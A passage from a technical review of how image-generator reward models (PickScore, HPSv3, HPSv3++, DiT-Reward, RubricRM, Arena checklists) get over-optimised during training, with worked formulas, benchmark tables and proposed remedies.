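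Many methods add to the problem by subtracting the average score of the images for a prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. Three images that score 0.279, 0.280 and 0.281 then get the same training signal as three that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, even if the first three differ only by noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes much of the trouble with reward models whose scores lie close together to this step. In its experiments, HPSv2's score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. The same happened later in training with UnifiedReward, whose scores are more spread out.

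### Over-optimisation in numbers

Most methods include a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the distribution of images that maximises the reward minus this penalty:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one image scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^{1/\beta}$, so a weak penalty turns small differences in score into large differences in probability.

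Suppose only two things matter in an image. Good lighting adds one point to the reward and one point to how much people like the image. An unrequested person adds two points to the reward but takes two points off people's liking. The original generator gets the lighting right in 30% of images and adds a person in 1%, independently of each other. The formula gives these results:

| Penalty | Average reward | Average liking | Images with an unrequested person | Accuracy on this generator's pairs |
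|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1% | 95% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.68 | 0.40 | 7% | 77% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.47 | 0.05 | 36% | 30% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 2.89 | −0.98 | 97% | 54% |

The reward rises in every row. People like the images more at first, because the main change is better lighting, and then less as people the prompt didn't ask for come to dominate the images. All the rows below the second show over-optimisation.

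The last column leaves out pairs whose images are alike in both respects. On a fixed test set from the original generator, the reward model's accuracy would stay at 95% throughout, although by the third row it is wrong on most pairs from the generator being trained. Its accuracy on the trained generator's pairs then partly recovers, but this is misleading, because nearly every image now has an unrequested person and the two images in a pair seldom differ in that respect. Comparing the trained generator's images with the original generator's would still expose the error.

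The penalty may protect less in practice than the formula suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that training computes it only on images the current generator makes, so once the generator stops making some kind of image, nothing in the training signal brings it back. An earlier study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a second reward model in place of people. At a given distance from the original model, adding a penalty raised the score that training could reach on the first reward model but did not measurably improve the second model's score.

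Training the reward model on more comparisons lets a generator move further from the original model before the benefit runs out, but this limit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the original model. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, allowing more divergence does not improve performance. This result also comes from a setup in which a large reward model supplied the feedback.

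Training also reduces variety. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring image for each prompt, even if the reward model is perfect. Liu and colleagues show generators trained on PickScore repeatedly producing similar subjects and compositions. Pairwise accuracy can't measure this loss, because voters judge one pair at a time and don't see how similar the generator's images have become.

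### An early study and a correction for confidence

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called TIA2 to find out which reward models were safe to train against. It has 550 prompts: 100 from varied sources, 150 that ask for a number of objects, such as three deer, and 300 that combine two objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 50 images for each prompt. Three annotators labelled each of the 27,500 images good or bad, mainly by whether it matched the prompt. The majority label was good for about 42% of the images.

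The first three columns below show how often a good image scored higher than a bad one for the same prompt (guessing would give 50%). The last column shows average precision over the five highest-scoring images, which is 1 if all five are good.

| Scoring model | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects | Top five, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 59.5% | 71.7% | 0.674 |
| BLIP-2 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 0.648 |
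| ImageReward | 76.1% | 65.7% | 77.4% | 0.755 |
| PickScore | 74.7% | 73.1% | 78.5% | 0.779 |
| TextNorm | 78.8% | 80.7% | 84.4% | 0.841 |

On the varied prompts, ImageReward is slightly better than PickScore over all the images but slightly worse on the top five. The top images matter more for training because the generator learns to make those. Ordinary accuracy gives a mistake between two mediocre images the same weight as a mistake about the best one.

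To test the effect of optimizing for the reward, Kim and colleagues first used best-of-N selection with 16, 64 and 256 images. With BLIP-2 as the scorer, the selected images got worse as N grew. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, either on the ten highest-scoring of 100 images per prompt or with reinforcement learning. The resulting images had missing objects, extra objects and wrong counts, and excessive training also made them look less realistic.

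These experiments demonstrate the problem but don't measure when it begins, because they didn't include human votes on images from successive stages of training. The evidence is mostly example images, and the fine-tuning used only ten prompts from each of the three sets. Kim and colleagues also chose each checkpoint (a saved version of the generator) by the score of the reward model used in training, so a reward model that overrated bad images would also have helped select a bad checkpoint.

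Their correction, TextNorm, checks whether an image scores well for its own prompt in particular. If the prompt asks for two dogs, a language model writes similar prompts with a different meaning, such as three dogs or two cats. The reward model scores the image against all of them, and the adjusted reward is

$$r^X(x,c_0) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,c_0)/\tau}}{e^{\,r(x,c_0)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\,r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

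where $c_0$ is the real prompt, $c_1$ to $c_m$ are the contrasting ones, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the result responds to differences. For example, with $\tau = 1$:

| Image | "two dogs" | "three dogs" | "two cats" | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.49 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.70 |

Image A has the higher raw score, but it scores almost as well for three dogs, so the adjustment puts B first.

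The version in the results table also averages the adjusted rewards of ImageReward and PickScore, and on two of the three prompt sets it subtracts a penalty when the two models disagree. Much of the improvement comes from using two models. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone ranks a good image above a bad one 76.4% of the time. The contrasting prompts raise this to 78.0%, and adding ImageReward raises it to 82.2%. Kim and colleagues tuned the settings lightly on the same benchmark, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

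They then asked people to compare the fine-tuned generators. After fine-tuning on selected images, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on matching the prompt, with similar image quality. After reinforcement learning, its advantage on matching was even larger, but its image quality was worse. They suspect this is because the benchmark's annotators cared mostly about the match. Another possible reason is that the formula cancels out anything that raises an image's score by the same amount under every prompt, which includes a bias towards glossy pictures but also real sharpness and good lighting. A generator trained on the adjusted reward therefore gets little credit for general quality.

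### Training on the preference reward alone

Ban and colleagues repeated the test with much newer generators. They trained FLUX.2-dev on 10,000 prompts from Arena users, once with PickScore as the only reward and once with Arena's reward model. They did the same with Ideogram 4, a commercial generator with open weights, but added a reward for rendering requested text correctly because training had damaged that ability.

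A multimodal judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared images from each trained generator with images from its original on 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 judged the same comparisons as a check. The table gives the share won by the trained generator, with 95% intervals where available.

| Generator | Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena reward model | 50.7% (48.0–53.3) | 41.7% (39.4–44.1) |
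| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% (43.4–48.7) | 51.7% (49.2–54.1) |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena reward model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

None of the eight results shows a clear improvement, even though the FLUX.2-dev figures come from the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. The same checkpoints would probably score slightly lower on new prompts. Ban and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the results don't show how much runs vary.

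For FLUX.2-dev, both rewards kept rising while judged quality soon levelled off and then fell. With PickScore, the trained generator was already behind the original at the first checkpoint, after 30 steps. When judged only on faithfulness to the prompt, both versions won less than half of their comparisons, and their win rate kept falling. On aesthetics, the version trained with Arena's reward model stayed level with or ahead of the original. Ban and colleagues conclude that a single score lets gains in appearance make up for missing content. Optimising faithfulness alone did even worse, with a win rate of 36.6%, so the problem isn't specific to reward models trained on votes.

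Ideogram 4 declined more than the other generator according to both judges. It started higher on Arena's leaderboard (1204 points against 1133), so it may have had less room for real improvement, making it easier to raise the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. But the two generators differ in many other ways, and two cases can't establish the cause.

These verdicts come from models. Ban and colleagues also tested trained generators with Arena's human voters, but only ones trained with a combination of rewards. The model judges disagree about which reward is better for FLUX.2-dev. Gemini favours Arena's reward model by 4.6 points and GPT-5.4 favours PickScore by 10, so at least one of them must systematically favour certain images.

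Random mistakes by the judges can't explain Ideogram 4's losses. If a judge were right 70% of the time and its errors were random, a generator that lost every comparison would still appear to win 30% of them. Ideogram 4's win rate is lower, at 26.6%, so on these pairs the judge must either be more accurate or make errors in one direction.

### Which faults raise the score

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults: garbled or unrequested text and a drift towards a photographic style. In one image, meaningless strings of characters appeared on a napkin. Another prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, but the trained generator made something close to a photograph.

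These faults come from a version of FLUX.2-dev trained on preference, faithfulness and a further reward that penalises unrequested additions, not from the preference-only runs. That last reward applied only to prompts classified as strict, about 3,100 of the 10,000, so it did nothing to discourage stray lettering on most prompts. The faults persisted despite the extra rewards, but the audit can't show how common they are when preference is the only reward. Ban and colleagues also don't say how many of the 205 cases had each fault.

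Training against other reward models produces different faults. Kao and colleagues trained a generator against HPSv3 and gave it a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. It added a person, and the image still got a high score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which builds a reward model from an image generator's own network, also reports unrequested people, and a drift towards anime when the prompt doesn't ask for realism. The drift towards anime is nearly the opposite of the drift towards photography, so a filter designed for one reward model's faults could miss another's.

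### Why best-of-N selection is a gentler test

The best-of-eight experiment by Hu and colleagues is the best evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness. Judges with higher scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2 generally chose better images, with a correlation above 0.8 for both generators tested, one strong and one weaker.

That correlation is imprecise because it is based on only seven judges. A correlation of exactly 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. Still, a chance result is less likely because the correlation was strong for both generators and on the benchmark's three other tasks. Success was measured with a separate benchmark's metric, not human votes.

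Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence about training, because best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, notes that selection finds good images only if the generator already makes them often enough, whereas reinforcement learning changes how often it makes them. Selection is limited in the same way for bad images. If the generator makes a certain kind of image with probability $p$, best-of-N selection returns one with probability at most $1-(1-p)^N$, which it reaches if that kind always scores highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly shows that the KL divergence of the distribution of selected images from the generator's original distribution is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

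| N | Largest KL divergence | Fault in 1% of original images | Fault in 0.1% of original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | at most 7.7% | at most 0.8% |
| 64 | 3.2 | at most 47% | at most 6.2% |
| 256 | 4.5 | at most 92% | at most 23% |

In the lettering example, 150 small updates raised the share of images with unwanted lettering from 0.1% to 60%. Choosing the best of eight images could raise it to at most 0.8%, even with a reward model that always preferred lettering. A reward model that seriously misjudges rare images could therefore do well in the experiment and still ruin a generator trained on its scores.

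The mildness comes from choosing among only eight images. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that best-of-N selection both improved and over-optimised language models at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Selecting from hundreds of images is therefore not inherently safe, as BLIP-2's choices showed. But each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many images, so strong selection takes a lot of computation, whereas a training run can increase the divergence by continuing.

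A benchmark could still be useful for choosing a reward model to train against. To show that, researchers would have to train copies of the same generator against different reward models and check whether people preferred the images from those trained against the more accurate ones. Hu and colleagues did not train any generators against their judges.

### A second reward model is not an independent check

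Developers often train a generator on one reward model and use others to check whether the generator has improved. This check works only if the other models make different mistakes from the one used in training.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, tested the practice on inpainting, with prompts that describe the missing part of a picture. For each picture, they generated 16 candidates, scored them with one of nine reward models, and made a preference pair from the best and the worst. They trained the generator on these pairs and then scored its output with all the reward models and with GPT-4, which gave marks out of 100 for appearance, coherence and match with the prompt. These are some of the results for a generator called BrushNet:

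| Reward model used in training | HPSv2 score | HPSv3 score | PickScore score | GPT-4 mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.51 | 5.75 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 5.75 | 22.25 | 82.7 |

HPSv2 looks like a better training reward than PickScore when judged by HPSv3, but PickScore looks clearly better when judged by GPT-4. HPSv3 is a poor independent check on HPSv2 because it was partly trained on HPSv2's dataset. As Shen and colleagues added more training pairs chosen by HPSv2, the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor improved, but GPT-4's marks fell considerably in the later stages. They hypothesise that the reward models share biases.

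Judging by example images, training with HPSv2 led to bright lighting, vivid colours and crowded detail, while training with PickScore led to dim lighting, muted colours and simpler compositions. On 500 pairs judged by volunteers, however, the two reward models had almost the same accuracy, 82% and 80%. Reward models with similar accuracy on a fixed test can therefore have opposite effects in training.

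The effect also depends on the generator. BrushNet's images were already vivid, and training with HPSv2 made them too vivid. FLUX.1 Fill, the other generator in the study, made plainer images, and training it with HPSv2 led to higher GPT-4 scores than training it with any other single reward model. A reward model's bias can help a generator that has the opposite bias, at least until training overcorrects.

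GPT-4 may have biases of its own. It agreed with the volunteers on 86% of the 500 pairs, only slightly more often than HPSv2 did. The volunteers didn't judge images from the stages at which GPT-4's scores fell.

A second reward model's overall accuracy can overstate how well it detects the first model's mistakes, because the two models may share errors. Training leads the generator towards images that the first model overrates. Suppose the second model is right on 70% of ordinary pairs. If its errors were unrelated to the first model's, it would still catch about 70 of every 100 overrated images. If it overrated 60 of those images too, it would catch at most 40, and its average score could rise along with the first model's.

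A falling score on the second model is therefore more informative than a rising one. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, PickScore was not used in training. Its score rose with the training reward at first, then levelled off or fell, which was a useful warning. If it had kept rising, the images might have been improving, or both models might have been overrating images with unrequested people.

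## Do more votes, larger backbones or written criteria help outside the training distribution?

Written criteria have the strongest evidence of helping outside the training distribution. When researchers trained small judges to write criteria before comparing two images, accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose by five to seven points. Training the same judges on the same votes without criteria changed accuracy by less than two points. Newer training images also seem to help, though the evidence is thinner. The tests of more votes and of a new kind of backbone used data close to the training data.

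| Remedy | Result | Judged by | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More votes | win rate of the trained generator rises from 53.7% to 64.2% | one model judge | new prompts from the site that supplied the votes |
| Newer images (HPSv3++) | 86.7% on HPDv3, up from 76.9% | human labels | held-out part of a training dataset |
| Newer images (HPSv3++) | 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, up from 70.8% | human labels | a different dataset |
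| Generator as backbone (DiT-Reward) | 77.6% on HPDv3, against 76.9% for HPSv3 | human labels | held-out part of a training dataset |
| Written criteria (RubricRM) | 72.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from 66.9% | human labels | a different dataset, with one prompt source in common |
| Checklists combined with votes | FLUX.2-dev rises from 1132.8 to 1202 Elo | live human votes | new prompts from the site that supplied the training prompts |

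### More votes

Ban and colleagues saved Arena's reward model at several points during its single pass through the votes. They trained FLUX.2-dev against each saved version, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare each trained generator's images with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts. The update counts below are based on their batch size of about 1,000 pairs.

| Preference pairs seen | Updates to the reward model | Win rate over the original generator |
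|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | about 100 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | about 500 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | about 5,400 | 64.2% |

Two-thirds of the gain came between 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. But the model trained on 10,000 pairs had received only about ten small updates, and its scoring head was new, so it may have done badly because it had too little training rather than too little data. Training a separate model for many passes over the same 10,000 pairs would be a fairer test of a small dataset.

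The next 5.5 million pairs added 3.5 points to the win rate. This gain could be due to chance, because each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points and Ban and colleagues used only one random seed.

The recipe also included two rewards based on written checklists. With the preference reward alone, the version trained on all the votes won only 50.7% of its comparisons, so the votes had a clear benefit only when combined with the checklist rewards.

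Which reward model does better also depends on the judge. In the same recipe, Arena's reward model led to a higher win rate than PickScore according to Gemini (64.2% against 58.1%) but a lower one according to GPT-5.4 (56.1% against 61.1%). PickScore dates from 2023 and learned from about a tenth as many pairs.

The votes, training prompts and test prompts all came from Arena's users. FLUX.2-dev is also on Arena's leaderboard, so some of the votes may be about its images. The only distribution shift that this experiment certainly includes is the one that training itself causes, so the experiment can't show whether millions of Arena votes would help with another site's prompts or with a generator that the voters had never seen.

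### Newer images and a score that adapts

*HPSv3++* updates HPSv3 with preferences over images from Qwen-Image. The new dataset, HPDv3++, starts from about 185,000 prompts with six images each. Annotators picked the best and worst image for each prompt twice, once for prompt adherence and once for aesthetic quality. Each choice of best and worst gave one preference pair, unless the images looked equally good.

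Both images in each pair come from the same model, but they are the best and worst of six, so they differ more than two random images would. This makes the pairs easier than ordinary same-model pairs.

HPSv3++ then checked the labels with two automatic judges, HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B, and discarded a pair if both disagreed with the annotator. After this and some prompt cleaning, about 212,000 of the original 309,000 pairs remained. The filter catches careless mistakes, but it also removes pairs on which people are right and both models are wrong, which are the most useful ones for correcting those models. By contrast, the panel behind Multimodal RewardBench 2 removed pairs that were easy for models, so accuracies on the two tests can't be compared.

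Training has two stages. The first teaches the model the new preferences while protecting the old ones. At each step, the team computes one gradient from new pairs and another from HPDv3 pairs. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative or zero, they remove the conflicting part of the new gradient:

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

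For example, if $g_{\text{new}} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (-1, 1)$, their inner product is −2 and the projected gradient is $(2, 2)$. This is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so a small step along it should leave performance on the HPDv3 batch roughly unchanged.

The second stage makes the score depend on two more inputs. One is an estimate of how capable the generator is, which a small network called the Capability Encoder computes from the images for a prompt. The other is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the generator's training has progressed. The same image can therefore get different scores early and late in training, which can't happen with an ordinary reward model.

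The team trained these inputs on some labelled pairs and many unlabelled images. The unlabelled images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image, and from successive checkpoints of generators trained against the first-stage model. The training loss favours widely spread scores for the same prompt, especially for strong generators and late stages of training.

A wider spread of scores is weak evidence of better judgement. Doubling all of a model's scores widens the spread but leaves the images in the same order. Training methods that divide by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores would also cancel the doubling. In the team's check, training the model to widen the spread left its HPDv3 accuracy at about 77.5%.

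The team measured accuracy after each stage:

| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 with a newer backbone | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The ten-point gain on HPDv3 in the second stage is surprising because that stage's labelled pairs all came from HPDv3++. The gain may come from a part of the loss that ranks images from different generators. HPDv3's pairs also compare different generators, so a model that learned to recognise the stronger one would score higher on them. This can't explain the gains on HPDv3++, where both images in a pair come from Qwen-Image. The team also compared three versions of the Capability Encoder on these same test sets and kept the best, which probably makes the final figures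 slightly too high.

The final model was trained on the training splits of both datasets, so none of the three columns is out of distribution for it. GenAI-Bench is a better test, and HPSv3++ scores 76.3% there, 5.5 points more than HPSv3 and 2.4 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in Kan and colleagues' comparison. But the images in GenAI-Bench date from 2024 or earlier, so the result shows that HPSv3++ generalises to another dataset, not that it can judge images from generators newer than Qwen-Image. Some of the gain may come from the newer backbone.

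Twelve annotators also compared two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, one trained against HPSv3++ and one against HPSv3. They preferred the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons. They didn't compare either version with the original Qwen-Image, so HPSv3++ could have improved the generator or only damaged it less than HPSv3 did. The team used an aggressive training setting for this generator and reports that differences between the two rewards are harder to see under milder settings.

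Automatic tests of other generators give mixed results. GenEval checks whether an image has the requested objects, counts and positions. After 500 steps, FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose from 0.870 to 0.903 with HPSv3++ and fell to 0.825 with HPSv3. Stable Diffusion XL's score fell from 0.869 to 0.831 with HPSv3++ and to 0.803 with HPSv3.

### A different or larger backbone

The backbone of *DiT-Reward* is an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Its network has about eight billion parameters in 38 layers, which process the prompt and a compressed version of the image together.

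To score an image, DiT-Reward compresses it, adds a tiny amount of noise (because the generator learned from noisy images) and runs it through the generator once with the prompt. It averages the image's internal representation at each of four layers, joins the four averages, and feeds them to a small network that outputs one number. Training uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

DiT-Reward uses the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of the backbone. All four tests come from datasets in that mixture.

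| Accuracy (%) | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| DiT-Reward, generator frozen | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| DiT-Reward, smaller generator | 57.9 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

DiT-Reward scores highest on every test, but three of its leads are smaller than one percentage point. Its largest lead, on Pick-a-Pic, depends on the DiT-Reward team's own measurement of HPSv3, 65.1%. The HPSv3 paper reported 72.8%, which would put HPSv3 well ahead on that test.

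In the frozen version, the generator's weights stay fixed and only the small scoring network learns from votes. It still reaches 72.3% on HPDv3, compared with 63.5% for CLIP-H when Ma and colleagues trained it on the same mixture. However, it does no better than CLIP without any preference training on the ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic tests, where the paired images are closer in quality and often come from one family of generators. The generator's representations may therefore be more useful for identifying which generator made an image, or whether it is a photograph, than for choosing between two images of similar quality.

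The larger version of DiT-Reward scores about six to nine points higher than the smaller one across all four tests. The smaller version uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters. This comparison covers only two sizes, on familiar datasets.

The best evidence on whether larger backbones help outside the training distribution comes from judges without preference training. In tests by Kan and colleagues, Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 397 billion parameters scored 63.3%, 66.9% and 72.7% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. (Their main comparison gives 66.3% for the 9-billion-parameter model.) Larger judges did better, but going from 9 to 397 billion parameters added only about six points.

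A larger backbone doesn't guarantee a better reward for training a generator. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against several reward models, and Gemini 3 Flash compared each trained version with the original model. The version trained against PickScore won 52.2% of comparisons. The one trained against HPSv3, which has a much larger backbone and was trained on more votes, won 32.9%. A linear mixture of four preference models won 38.2%.

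DiT-Reward was also used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the generator it was built from. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave scores out of 10 to images from 18 checkpoints.

| Average overall rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained against HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained against DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

Both automated judges rated DiT-Reward above HPSv3 at every checkpoint, but no people judged the images. The DiT-Reward images were more realistic and detailed and had better visual quality, though they matched the prompt slightly less well. Over-optimisation became visible after roughly 1,000 steps with both rewards. HPSv3 led to excessive contrast and saturation, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and added faces not mentioned in the prompt. The new backbone changed the faults but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

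DiT-Reward can score the generator's compressed images without first turning them into pixels. This takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3, but it only works if the generator and the reward model use the same compressed format.

### Criteria written for each prompt

RubricRM, from Kan and colleagues, first lists the aspects that matter for the prompt, gives each a weight and describes what each score from 0 to 4 means. It then scores both images and picks the one with the higher weighted total.

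One of Kan and colleagues' training examples has the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot". The reference scores come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the training material.

| Criterion | Weight | Reference scores, A and B | RubricRM's scores, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 40% | 1 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| Thematic depiction | 30% | 4 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Structural integrity | 30% | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
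| Weighted total | | 1.6 and 2.5 | 0.6 and 3.1 |

RubricRM correctly picks B but wrongly rates it better at showing the theme. Training on votes alone would give this answer full credit. Kan and colleagues instead reward agreement on each criterion and heavily penalize reversing the order, so the answer earns 0.63 out of 1.

For about 32,000 preference pairs, Gemini was given the prompt, both images and the human choice, and wrote criteria and scores. Answers were discarded if their weighted totals contradicted the human choice. Because Gemini was given the human choice, some criteria may be plausible justifications rather than the voter's real reasons.

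Kan and colleagues first trained RubricRM to imitate these answers, then improved its scores with reinforcement learning while keeping the criteria fixed. They also trained the same backbones on the same pairs with only the winner as the target, which makes theirs the most informative comparison for any remedy discussed here.

| Accuracy (%) | 4B, Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4B, GenAI-Bench | 9B, Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 9B, GenAI-Bench |
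|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 63.3 | 61.9 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Trained on winners only | 65.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| Trained on written criteria | 70.1 | 72.0 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 70.5 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

Training on winners alone raised accuracy on GenAI-Bench by about seven points but hardly changed it on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has newer images and harder prompts. The written criteria helped on both benchmarks. With them, the 9-billion-parameter backbone did about as well on Multimodal RewardBench 2 as the untrained 397-billion-parameter one.

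The criteria may not explain all of RubricRM's advantage over a model trained only on which image won. That model answers immediately, while RubricRM first writes a detailed analysis, which could help whatever its format. RubricRM was also trained on scores and explanations from Gemini, a much stronger judge, and could have gained some of Gemini's ability through them. Training another copy on Gemini's free-form reasoning about the same pairs, without weights or score levels, would show how much the criteria add.

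The training data were also newer than PickScore's, with pairs from recent generators such as GPT-Image and Seedream 5.0. Some prompts came from EvalMuse, which also supplied prompts for Multimodal RewardBench 2. But the models trained only on which image won used the same data, so familiarity with these generators and prompts can't explain why the written criteria did better.

### A checklist with dependencies

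Arena-T2I Hard uses written criteria to test generators. It has 310 difficult prompts, each with a checklist of about 30 yes-or-no questions. A language model writes the checklist from the prompt alone, and a multimodal judge answers the questions about each image. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

Some questions make sense only if the answer to an earlier one is "yes". Ban and colleagues therefore record these dependencies, and if a question fails, every question that depends on it fails too. Their example prompt is "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". Suppose one generator draws a red dog on a blue chair and another draws a grey cat on a blue chair. A lenient judge might treat the dog as the cat when answering some questions.

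| Question | Depends on | Red dog, no dependencies | Red dog, with dependencies | Grey cat, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | | no | no | yes |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 3. Is there a chair? | | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

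The two images tie without dependencies, but with them the image missing the cat loses three of its five points and the image with the wrong colour loses only one. The weighting is still crude, because an object's importance depends on how many details the prompt includes about it. An image missing the cat would lose only one point if the prompt included no other details about the cat.

Because the checklists don't use preference votes, they can't inherit a voter's taste or an old generator's style, but their accuracy depends on the judge that answers them. In a check with 100 images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator on 93.0% of the questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 70%, and even these two judges missed between 15% and 19% of the faults. With 18 questions per image, Qwen would get one or two wrong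 on a typical image, and two images of the same prompt may differ by no more than one or two answers.

Scores on Arena-T2I Hard only partly match the preferences of Arena's voters. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena's leaderboard but fourth for faithfulness among the 11 generators tested, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th on the leaderboard but tenth for faithfulness. Across the 11 generators, the rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.64. Votes and checklists therefore seem to measure partly different things, which is an argument for using both.

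Ban and colleagues tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore and a checklist reward together. People then cast 1,899 votes comparing its images with those of six alternatives, without seeing the model judge's verdicts.

| Compared with | Share of votes for PickScore plus checklist |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 55.9% |
| Trained against PickScore alone | 56.2% |
| Trained against HPSv3 alone | 63.0% |
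| Fine-tuned on selected images | 64.9% |
| Trained against four preference models | 70.2% |
| Trained against ImageReward alone | 95.5% |

With about 300 votes per comparison, each figure has a margin of error of up to six points, so the leads over the original generator and over PickScore alone are only just convincing.

Further tests of the checklist's design used Gemini 3 Flash. Without the dependencies, the trained generator won only 45.8% of its comparisons with the full version. Using the same checklist for every prompt lost 3.4 points. Replacing PickScore with a checklist about aesthetics lost 1.7 points, which is too small a difference to be sure of. So criteria can replace votes on aesthetics fairly well, but they take about ten times as much computation.

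### Combining checklists with a preference reward

In the later Arena study, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on three rewards at once. The preference reward came from either Arena's reward model or PickScore. A faithfulness checklist covered what the prompt asked for, and a constraint checklist covered what it ruled out. They rescaled each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the batch, so that none would dominate because of its units, and then added them:

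$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}$$

The gate $g$ is 1 for prompts that require strict adherence and 0 for all others. An Impressionist picture of a country road can include flowers or a passer-by that the prompt doesn't mention, and penalising them would only make the picture duller. When Ban and colleagues applied the constraint to every prompt, the win rate as judged by Gemini fell from 64.2% to 60.5% with Arena's reward model and from 58.1% to 52.0% with PickScore.

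A second run added detectors for the two faults found in the first, stray lettering and a drift towards photographs. If a detector fires on a prompt where the fault matters, a positive preference reward $\bar z_{\text{pref}}$ becomes 0. For example, an image with stray lettering might have a preference reward of 1.6 and a faithfulness reward of 0.1, while a clean one has 0.5 and 0.4. Without this veto, the image with lettering wins by 1.7 to 0.9. With it, that image loses by 0.1 to 0.9.

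Passing the detectors earns no reward. When Ban and colleagues added a separate reward for passing them, the win rate judged by Gemini fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with Arena's reward model and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore. Finally, they averaged the weights of the best generators from the two runs.

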